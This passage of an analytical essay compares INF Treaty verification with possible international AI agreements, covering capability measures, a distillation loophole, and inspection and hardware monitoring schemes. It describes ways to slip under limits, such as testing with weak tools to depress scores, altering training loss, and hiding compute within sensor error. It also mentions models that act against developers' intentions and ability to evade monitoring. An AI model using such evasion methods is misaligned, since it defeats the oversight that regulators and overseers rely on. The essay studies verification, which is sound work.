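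The ministry also brought up the Precision Strike Missile, a short-range American missile that the US Army had tested in October 2021 beyond its original design limit of 499 km. The Army fires it from HIMARS, a truck that launches several kinds of rocket. The ministry pointed out that under the INF Treaty, the test would have put every HIMARS launcher under the ban. This was correct, although the treaty had ended two years before the test. The same rule had put Russia's Iskander launchers at risk.

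Russia began its series of 9M729 strikes on Ukraine on 21 August 2025, according to Ukrainian officials, 17 days after the announcement. Pavel Podvig thought the timing significant, writing in a post quoted by The War Zone, "So, it appears that the moratorium on deployment was a thing." If Russia had been holding the missile back, the moratorium had some effect even though the West dismissed it.

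The timing suggests a link between the end of the moratorium and the new strikes, but the moratorium had not stopped Russia from using these weapons in war. Ukraine recorded two 9M729 launches in 2022, in the middle of the moratorium, and Russia fired its new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine in November 2024, nine months before it ended. Neither event clearly broke Putin's promise, which was not to deploy such missiles in certain regions and did not cover firing them from elsewhere. The War Zone suggested other reasons for the new strikes, including a shortage of other cruise missiles and a wish to send a message to NATO.

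The Western objection that Russia had already deployed the 9M729 is compatible with Podvig's point. Russia could have kept its existing battalions but refrained from adding more, moving them or using them regularly. Without inspections, other countries could not tell whether it had refrained.

### Deployments and talks in 2026

Russia now has a second missile of the formerly banned range, the Oreshnik, in production. Putin said in August 2025 that serial production had begun, and Belarus planned to host the missile from 2026. In December 2025, Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky said the move to Belarus was nearly complete, according to a post by Jeffrey Lewis listed in Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*.

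By July 2026, the Trump administration had cancelled the agreement on the deployment in Germany that Russia had cited in 2025, according to ntv's *Pistorius sieht Bewegung bei Tomahawk-Gesprächen mit USA* (2026). In June, ntv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026) had relayed a report that the Pentagon was afraid of provoking Russia. Germany then arranged to buy Tomahawks and station them at home, Reuters' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026) reported on 9 July. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that Washington had agreed to both the sale and the stationing, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Marschflugkörper "Tomahawk" soll "Fähigkeitslücke" schließen* (2026). Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026) cites internal documents that give 2031 as the date for the first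 missile, two years later than expected.

Other European countries are building their own missiles. Most of these are due from 2027, according to YAC News' *NATO plans deep strikes on Russian bases and factories if attacked* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Russia does not appear to have revived its moratorium after the American plan for Germany lapsed.

The United States and Russia quarrelled again at the end of August 2026, when American forces flew an Mk 41-type launcher into Norway during an exercise. Russia's Foreign Ministry said that missiles fired from it could reach Moscow, and that such deployments "reset to zero" the conditions for talks with Washington on strategic issues, as Reuters' *Russia slams US dispatch of missile system to Norway* (2026) reported. Its spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, added that the conditions for a productive dialogue did not currently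 exist, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Placing Missiles in Europe to Cancel Strategic Stability Talks Prerequisites* (2026).

The deployment lasted only a couple of hours before the Americans flew the launcher out of Norway again, a Norwegian military spokesman told the news agency NTB (*Russland kritiserer utplassering av amerikansk missilsystem i Trøndelag*). He said the aim was to show how quickly the allies could fly such a system to any part of the world. The demonstration also weakened the kind of assurance that Washington had offered in 2022, because an inspector who finds no Tomahawks at a site in Romania learns little about a launcher that can arrive by air the same afternoon.

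By then the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces had also expired. New START, signed in 2010, capped each country at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It ended on 5 February 2026, after a five-year extension. In 2020 General John Hyten, then the second most senior officer in the US armed forces, said its verification system gave "insight into the Russian nuclear forces". Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so New START, like the INF Treaty, had no inspections in its last years.

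Limits on missiles in Europe are being discussed again, but only as an idea. In November 2026, European diplomats told the Financial Times that their governments were ready to talk to Russia about restricting the deployment of certain missiles, according to Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026). They also wanted to revive the Open Skies Treaty, under which members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Such flights might find a launcher parked in the open, but they could not determine its missile's range.

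The Europeans are not yet part of the Abu Dhabi talks between Russia, Ukraine and the United States, and the diplomats doubted that the talks would succeed. On 19 November Putin said that Washington was urging him to include the Europeans and that he had invited them to Moscow first, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 193 · Putin invites the Europeans to Moscow* (2026). He also ruled out any military cooperation between Ukraine and Europe as part of a settlement.

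## What would an AI agreement measure, and could outsiders see it?

The INF Treaty limited the range a cruise missile was capable of, but outsiders could observe only the distance it had flown. An AI agreement would also need a measure, and developers and lawmakers have proposed three: training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model), the abilities a model shows in tests, and how well it predicts text. Outsiders can estimate only training compute, which has become a poor guide to what a model can do. The other two are closer to ability, but measuring them requires access to the model.

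### How developers build a model

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text and repeatedly adjusts its parameters so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing a program, and the developer's software reinforces whatever led to good results.

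Training an AI model takes a huge number of multiplications and additions. Developers use chips that do many of these calculations at once, and link thousands of these chips in data centres, which provide the power and cooling they need. The finished model is a file of parameters, and it can run on far fewer chips than were needed to train it.

### Training compute

Two laws already use training compute as a threshold. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ operations. Developers can calculate training compute before they start, and it corresponds to physical chips and electricity.

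Compute, however, is an input, and it doesn't measure what a system can do or what anyone has seen it do. A cap on Novator's budget would have limited the 9M729 in a similarly indirect way, without setting a limit on its range. A compute limit restrains ability only as long as compute and ability rise together, but developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of compute.

In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and many took far fewer. Some of them had advanced the state of the art, according to a Chinese-language report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Most of the models Anthropic released that year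 would therefore fall below California's threshold.

### Tested abilities

A test of a model's abilities works like the treaty's flight-test rule for ballistic missiles, because the score records what the model has done and so gives only a minimum for what it can do.

Developers specify in advance which abilities they consider dangerous and then test for them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, describes a demanding kind of test called a threat simulation. To find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, testers might ask novices to carry out a simulated version of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare the two groups' success rates.

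Test results depend on the testers' effort and access. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate forecasts for low and high "elicitation", the work put into the prompts, tools and supporting software around a model. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post about an earlier Anthropic model, argued that the British government's testers seemed to have had only shallow access, and that users with more time and better techniques might bring out dangerous abilities the testers had missed.

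Companies normally want high scores, so test designers mostly guard against exaggeration. Under a treaty, a developer near the limit would instead want a low score and could get one by testing with weak tools. Andrea Thompson raised the same objection in 2019 to a Russian test flight in which the Russians would have chosen both the missile and the fuel.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI follows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25 per cent. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent. Two models near that ceiling may differ greatly in ability but get similar scores.

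A treaty limit needs an upper bound on a model's abilities, meaning evidence that the model cannot do something. Companies already rely on such bounds to justify releasing models, according to the LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, which concludes that the benchmarks able to provide them are running out. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, similarly warned that tests of ability were not on track to play the role that governments and companies expected.

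Combining many tests helps with the ceiling. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that uses item response theory, a statistical method from school examinations. The method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so models that took different tests can share one scale. Anthropic has its own version, covering about 300 models and hundreds of tests. Most of those tests are internal, so outsiders cannot recalculate the scores. According to online notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

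### How well a model predicts text

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He thinks that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that other techniques mainly make use of it.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it did not see in training. Suppose a test text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in turn.

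1. Take the natural logarithm of each probability and drop the minus sign, which gives 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08.
2. The average is 1.39. Researchers call it the loss, or log-perplexity.
3. Raise e (about 2.718) to that power to get the perplexity, which is 4.

The model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text, which is a perplexity of about 2.7 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

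Eight days after Pachocki's post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, built on it in *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal addressed to companies rather than governments. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where that threshold should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

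Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called the loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but raised three objections to using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, sets out these objections with figures.

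His first objection is that the loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Two pairs of OpenAI models illustrate this, with ability scores from Anthropic's internal index:

| Models | Pretraining loss | Ability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower (better) for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on the loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

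The scores come from a competitor's private tests, but OpenAI's own data show the same pattern. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed almost all of that progress. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so the measure tracks recent models better than those of 2024 and 2025.

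Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change how it trains a model so that the model's loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. That would let the company evade the limit while giving up almost nothing.

He also expects that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

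Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats "missile" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 1.39. Another splits the word in two, giving "miss" a probability of 1/4 and then "ile" a probability of 1. Its losses are 1.39 and 0, so its average loss per token is half as large, although both models predicted the word equally well. Negotiators could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. Agreeing on a test text would be harder. OpenAI measures its models on its own internal source code, and Mowshowitz noted that the company admits this sample is small.

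Perplexity is a closer equivalent of a missile's range capability than test scores are, because it measures how well the pretrained model does its basic task. But it leaves out the second stage of training, as if the treaty had measured the 9M729's engine on a test stand and ignored the rest of the missile. Kaplan would keep the loss, from which perplexity is calculated, and add three measures: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring overall ability brings back the problems of testing.

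| Measure | What it records | How to stay under a limit without a weaker system |
|---|---|---|
| Range capability of a cruise missile | What the missile can do | Stop test flights early, to hide the range |
| Training compute | What the developer spent | Use more efficient methods |
| Tested abilities | What the model has done in tests | Test with weak tools or little effort |
| Perplexity | How well the pretrained model predicts text | Worsen the score, or rely on reinforcement learning |

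### An exemption for research

Negotiators of an AI agreement would probably want an exemption for research, much like the INF Treaty's exemption for fixed test launchers, since safety researchers need powerful models to study. Suppose that a treaty contains these two clauses (the clauses, models and figures here are invented):

- **Clause 1.** No party shall train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.
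- **Clause 2.** Clause 1 does not apply to training at a registered research centre, if the model is for study and not for use elsewhere.

In March a company trains a model called R at a registered centre, using 5 × 10²⁶ operations. R never leaves the centre, so clause 2 covers it.

In April the company trains a smaller model, D, at an ordinary data centre. This takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the limit, so clause 1 allows it. Much of D's training text is R's worked solutions to programming and mathematics problems. This technique, called distillation, can teach a small model much of what a large one knows, with far less compute than the small model would need to learn it on its own.

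The company releases D in June. It is now selling a model with nearly the abilities of one five times over the limit, and neither training run broke a rule. It could also have taken a shorter route and copied R's parameters to the ordinary data centre, trained the copy with another 2 × 10²⁵ operations and called the result D. If the treaty counts each run separately, that version is even further below the limit.

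A foreign government would see a busy research centre in March and a busy data centre in April, both as expected. To prove a breach, it would have to show that R's text or parameters had moved from one to the other. American officials had to make a similar connection when they asserted that "the same missile" had flown from the pad and the truck. They at least had flights to track, whereas the link between the two centres is a file.

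### Closing the gap in the text

One remedy would borrow from the INF Treaty's rules on types. A clause could place a model in the same family as any model whose parameters it started from or whose output it learned from, and apply the limit to the whole family. Both versions of D would then belong to R's family, and releasing either would break the rule. The treaty never defined "type", but an AI agreement would have to define "family". Because the internet is full of text written by AI, a strict definition would put almost all models in the same family. A looser one, covering only deliberate use above a certain share of the training text, would create a new threshold for governments to argue about.

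Another remedy is to add linked runs together. The distilled D would then count as 5.5 × 10²⁶ operations and the copied D as 5.2 × 10²⁶, both well over the limit. Existing laws do some of this. SB 53 adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run, which would catch the copied version. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also counts the compute used to generate artificial training data. That would cover the operations used to generate R's solutions, but it's unclear whether it would cover those used to train R.

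Adding up runs also deals with the problem that a run may have no clear end. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought it likely that both OpenAI and Anthropic keep pretraining models they have already built. Without a rule on linked runs, a company could stop just below the limit, save the model and start a "new" run from the saved copy.

An AI agreement could also require a party to announce the site, starting date and planned size of each exempt run, as the INF Treaty did for launches of research rockets. Any large run without notice would then be a breach, whatever its purpose, so an accuser would not have to prove, as clause 2 requires, what the company meant to do with the model. But notice would not reveal where D's training text came from.

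Negotiators could also replace the condition about purpose with conditions that others can check by counting, such as a list of named centres and a cap on the number of chips in each. The treaty's rule for research rockets worked this way.

### What outsiders could see

For AI, national technical means would mainly reveal buildings, electricity and chips.

The larger a run is, the more there is to see. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If it achieves 40 per cent of this in practice, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the run draws about 45 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 37,000 American homes.

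| Operations | Length of run | Chips | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 90 days | 320,000 | 450 |
| 10²⁶ | 90 days | 32,000 | 45 |
| 10²⁶ | 1 year | 8,000 | 11 |
| 10²⁵ | 90 days | 3,200 | 4.5 |

A 450-megawatt site is very hard to hide from satellites. It needs its own substation, heavy power lines and rows of cooling equipment, and construction takes many months. A site of 11 megawatts could look like an ordinary commercial data centre, or sit beside an aluminium smelter that uses many times as much power. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity, and a company can divide a run between several sites.

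Chip shipments are another source of information, because few companies can make the most advanced chips. Sales and customs records would give a rough ceiling on how many a country had imported, but would not cover chips made at home or smuggled in. The 32,000 chips in the example fit into 4,000 servers, which a few dozen lorries could carry.

None of this shows what a computation is for. The same chips, drawing about the same power, can train a model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather. A large training run can make a site's power use swing as thousands of chips calculate and pause in step, but batteries or filler calculations can smooth out the pattern. Anthropic has proposed publishing how it divides its compute between different uses, one of the three measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but an outsider looking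 at the building could not check that division.

Outsiders can estimate a site's capacity, the most computing it could do. Fabian Hoffmann's fuel figure for the 9M729 was also a maximum. A treaty could limit capacity itself, for example by capping the number of chips at any undeclared site. Such a rule would be closer to a limit on range capability than a cap on training runs would be, because it would apply regardless of what the owner had done with the chips. It would also restrict a great deal of harmless computing.

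### Where the missile comparison fails

Analysts identified the 9M729 in Ukraine from fragments stamped with its name. If someone uses a model to write an attack on a computer network, investigators may recover the code, but it isn't marked with the model's name. A released model is easier to examine than the missile in that anyone with access can test it. Outsiders cannot see unreleased models. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic's charts of 4 December included three of them, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model had a markedly higher ability score than the strongest model the company had released. Outsiders learned of that score because Anthropic chose to publish it.

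Models are also easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Each missile destroyed under the INF Treaty left one fewer in the arsenal, but a government could delete a banned model in front of inspectors and keep another copy. Washington demanded the verified destruction of every 9M729 missile, and that remedy has no reliable equivalent for a model once its parameters exist.

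The hardest problem for a compute limit is that the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, whereas a missile's range stays the same unless somebody rebuilds the missile. The commenter backslashN saw McCandlish's disclosure as very bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. One of them, Plan A, would make advances in training methods public, on the reasoning that monitors would be watching every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If strong models need fewer chips than the plan assumes, small unmonitored sites become dangerous sooner. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A had allowed for, and that a pause could not last as long.

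Nesov disagreed in part. McCandlish was speaking of most Claude models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The important question is how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that newer methods make each operation about three times as productive. If so, matching it would now take about 10²⁶ operations, which is still a large run.

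But Nesov's own figures show how quickly the margin could shrink. If training efficiency tripled three times, a model that once needed 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations would fit under a limit of 10²⁶, and the 45-megawatt site in the table could train it in 90 days. To keep permitted models from becoming more capable, negotiators would have to lower the compute limit year after year, agreeing each time on how much more efficient training had become. The companies hold most of the data needed to estimate that.

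## What access would an AI agreement need to settle a dispute?

To settle a dispute under an AI agreement, inspectors would need to enter the data centre, read reliable records of what its chips had done, and repeat part of the work on machines that both governments trusted. Someone would also need the authority to announce the result. Researchers have described the inspections in detail, though some of the equipment needed does not exist yet. They have paid less attention to who would decide whether a country had broken the agreement, and the most detailed draft treaty appears to let the United States or China block a finding against itself.

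### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, interviewed 18 experts and broke the job of checking into four questions:

1. Did the declared computing really produce the model or results that the owner reports?
2. Does the declared model meet the rules when someone tests it?
3. Do the declared jobs account for all the work that the known data centres did?
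4. Does anyone have a large data centre that they have not declared?

A cheater needs to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. The scheme covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months.

The invented company in the earlier example trained a large model, R, at an exempt research centre, then used R's answers to train a smaller model, D, for sale. If a foreign government accused it of breaking the rules, two of the questions would be whether the text and code it declared for D really produced D, and whether the research centre had spent time writing D's training text. Satellites cannot answer either question. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that one state cannot reliably learn in detail what another is computing, so the accused has to cooperate.

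### Inspectors in the building

The most complete plan for on-site inspectors comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it began. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared building under continuous monitoring.

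Unlike the Americans at Votkinsk, who stayed outside the factory gates, these inspectors would work inside, but they would see only racks of servers. They could count chips, check seals and review paperwork, but not watch a calculation. Their main use would be to stop the owner from tampering with other monitoring equipment and to report at once if it failed, as the Americans did in 1990.

Governments could send such inspectors now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today but labour-intensive, and notes that periodic visits cannot provide continuous monitoring. Resident inspectors would provide it, but would require even more labour. As a precedent, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

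For suspected secret sites, the draft treaty provides challenge inspections:

1. A government with credible information asks for a visit.
2. The treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, approves it by consensus.
3. The host country must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials of another party may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave.
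4. A team that both the accuser and the accused have approved goes in.
5. The team reports only what bears on the agreement.

Each country would have to accept up to 20 such visits a year. Watching the exits would detect the removal of chips, which are bulky, but an owner could erase a model or send it elsewhere by cable long before the team arrived. Inspectors could therefore establish whether an undeclared data centre exists, but perhaps not what it was used for.

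The inspectors also need to know where to look. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 advanced chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think a site with fewer than 100 could be very hard to find. Baker and colleagues treat these inspections as a supplement to stronger methods, because an owner could put a data centre underground or underwater, or spread the work over many small sites.

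### Devices on chips, cables and power lines

Since a person cannot see a calculation, most researchers want machines to help. Baker and colleagues describe three approaches.

The first uses security features inside the AI chips, which would run only approved system software and keep signed records of their work. This would reveal the most, but the chips' owner might break the protection. A graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security chip in 2020. Fixing a flaw could mean replacing the chips, and four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

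The second approach attaches separate devices to the cables between chips to record a random sample of the traffic, which inspectors would compare with the job the owner declared. Simple versions could go onto existing equipment, but the most thorough would require manufacturers to redesign hardware beside the chips.

The third uses sensors such as power meters to estimate how much computing a site has done. Suppose meters show 32,000 H100s working for 90 days. At 40 per cent of top speed, they would have done about 10²⁶ operations, but the owner's declared jobs add up to only 6 × 10²⁵. The rest could have gone into a secret training run. The owner might reply that its software was poor and ran the chips at 24 per cent of top speed, which would also explain the gap. Inspectors could test this by repeating some of the declared jobs. If those jobs ran at 40 per cent, the owner would still have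 4 × 10²⁵ operations to explain.

The sensors have a margin of error. If their estimate could be off by 10 per cent, the owner of this site could hide 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model that the EU's AI Act presumes to pose systemic risk.

These devices could also spy on the owner or sabotage the site. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple design, keep the devices off the internet and take apart a random sample to check for hidden functions.

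A different kind of device could show whether chips are where the owner says they are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes timing a chip's reply to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within four milliseconds of the server's request, the chip must be within about 600 km, since the signal has to travel both ways. The method is new to export enforcement but barely intrudes on the owner. It shows roughly where a chip is, but not what the chip is being used for.

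None of this is ready for a treaty between rivals. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for example that developers can split training between small sites with little loss and that the rules would cover secret military work.

### Repeating part of a training run

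A training run has one great advantage over a missile test, which is that inspectors can repeat it. The procedure might work like this:

1. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and code it used between them.
2. For each copy it gives the other side a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Any later change to the file would produce a different hash, but the hash does not reveal the contents.
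3. Inspectors pick some intervals at random.
4. Computers that both sides trust start from the earlier copy and repeat the training up to the next one.
5. If the result matches the saved copy closely enough, that interval passes.

Sampling makes this practical. If a developer had falsified 10 per cent of the intervals and inspectors repeated 30 at random, the inspectors would have a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one false interval. In a run of 1,000 intervals, 30 are 3 per cent of the work. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, that is still 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or almost a month's work for 3,200 H100s, so the trusted computers would need a substantial data centre of their own.

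Researchers demonstrated this kind of check in experiments in 2023, but Baker and colleagues warn of an unsolved problem, that a developer might design data and code to fool it. The check would also expose the model, the data and the code, which are a company's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a jointly verified data centre for such work. Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which the inspecting side supplies and guards the chips, while the model's owner controls what information leaves the room, ideally only "pass" or "fail".

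Repeating the training would only partly settle the dispute over D. If the company had secretly started from a copy of R, a repeat from the declared starting point would not produce D. If it had instead trained D on R's answers, the repeat would produce D, because the company did train D on that text. Inspectors would then need the research centre's records of R's output to find out where the text came from.

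Nobody could have repeated Russia's missile flights of the late 2000s, but inspectors could examine a disputed training run directly if its owner had kept the files. Those files might be needed years later, since Washington raised the missile with Moscow five years after the first test. Baker and colleagues suggest storing users' prompts and a model's answers for perhaps only days, to protect privacy, but the evidence about R would consist of those prompts and answers. Cost is no obstacle to keeping them longer, because by the paper's figures, storing text for a month costs about 0.02 per cent of what it costs a large model to process it, so five years would cost around 1 per cent.

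### Employees as witnesses

Large AI projects employ many people who would know about a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. To let them talk safely, Baker and colleagues propose that companies send relevant employees on regular visits to an office that the other side has secured. Every visit would last the same length of time, so the company could not tell who had reported a violation. Scher and colleagues would also cancel confidentiality contracts that prevent such reports, offer asylum to informants and their families, and make retaliation a violation in itself.

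Governments could quickly set up a way for insiders to report cheating, because it needs no new technology. It would deter cheating, since a government planning to cheat would have to trust everyone involved, and it might also detect it. It would rarely settle a dispute alone, because the accused government could call the witness a liar. A small, loyal and closely watched team might also keep the secret, and Baker and colleagues expect such teams to become easier to assemble as AI takes over more of the engineering.

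The table compares the methods.

| Method | Main use | Readiness | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | Deter tampering | Now | The code and data they review |
| Challenge inspections | Settle whether a secret site exists | Now, if governments agree | Anything else at the site |
| Security features in chips | Detect and settle | Years away, and may need new chips | Everything, if someone breaks them |
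| Cable devices and sensors | Detect hidden work | Years away | Data, if someone hides a spying function in them |
| Repeating training | Settle what a run produced | Shown in experiments, but open to tricks | Model, data and code, unless the site is secure |
| Employee reports and interviews | Detect and deter | Now | Trade or state secrets outside the agreement |

### The case against deep access

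The strongest objection is that governments will not accept access on this scale. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring, which must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying without revealing so much that it threatens the state's security. A Belfer Center notice for a seminar by Vaynman, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, adds that information collected to check an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or targets. The INF Treaty's rule against opening canisters said to hold legal missiles was a compromise between proving compliance and protecting security.

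*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how the overlap between a technology's civilian and military uses affects arms control agreements. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws two tests from that work. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian versions of a technology are hard to tell apart, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is built into much else that a state does. AI fails both tests, because the same chips can run a customer service program or analyse spy photographs, and *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

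It makes an exception for superintelligence, where it argues that control could succeed even with an imperfect balance between openness and secrecy. This depends on governments believing, as its subtitle puts it, that such a race is "self-defeating", since a state that gains nothing by winning has less to lose by revealing more. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) observed that states were probably less willing to accept burdensome checks for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a lower priority, though this might change. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes strong political will.

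Another option is to have a computer check a secret file and reveal only whether it passed, whereas an inspector who measures a missile learns its length. If that works, inspectors could learn much more about compliance without learning more secrets. But both sides would have to trust the computer, and such hardware has a poor security record.

Politics can also change faster than technology. According to the publisher's summary on the New Books Network, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. The INF Treaty fits this argument, since Moscow accepted on-site inspection only under Gorbachev.

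For sensitive sites such as military data centres, Scher and colleagues would allow fewer foreign visitors and rely more on automatic monitoring. This might persuade armies to accept the treaty, but governments would also know that these sites were the best places to cheat.

### Access that governments have now

Some governments can already examine AI models, though not to check a rival state. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, in which it tested AI for safety on hardware that kept each party's information private. The pilot is a small working example of the technical reply to Coe and Vaynman, but the company had agreed to take part.

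The EU's AI Act goes further because it is binding. Under Article 92, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it, including its source code, if the company's documents are not enough or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The Act applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in the EU, so the Commission already has a right to examine technology developed abroad. The Act also extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report violations.

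Even so, the Commission could not settle a dispute like the one over D. It regulates models on the European market, and its leverage over a company depends on that company wanting to sell there. It cannot send inspectors to a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia, check how many operations the chips there performed, or demand anything from a foreign army.

### How long access lasts and where it reaches

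Scher and colleagues set no end date for the ban or the inspections, whereas the INF Treaty's inspections ended after 13 years. Under their proposal, if the treaty's technical body cannot be sure what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off and let others confirm that they stay off. Neither the INF Treaty nor New START had such a rule. Its weakness is that a faulty sensor could close down an honest company. A better version might start with extra inspections and order a shutdown only if those failed.

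A government could still leave the agreement. The draft requires 12 months' notice, twice as long as the INF Treaty required, and the departing country would have to surrender or disable its large groups of chips before leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond past treaties. A government leaving to build a banned system would be very unlikely to give up the chips it needed.

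The missile case supports a right to visit undeclared places, because Russia could have developed the 9M729 in any building that the 1987 lists left out. But the draft's version needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could refuse a visit to its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the idea, lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its Executive Council vote to stop it. Baker and colleagues point out that no such inspection has taken place. Governments may be reluctant to request one because the request is itself an accusation. The INF Treaty's short-notice visits avoided this problem because they were routine. An AI agreement could give each party a yearly quota of visits and let it use some of them for undeclared sites without giving a reason.

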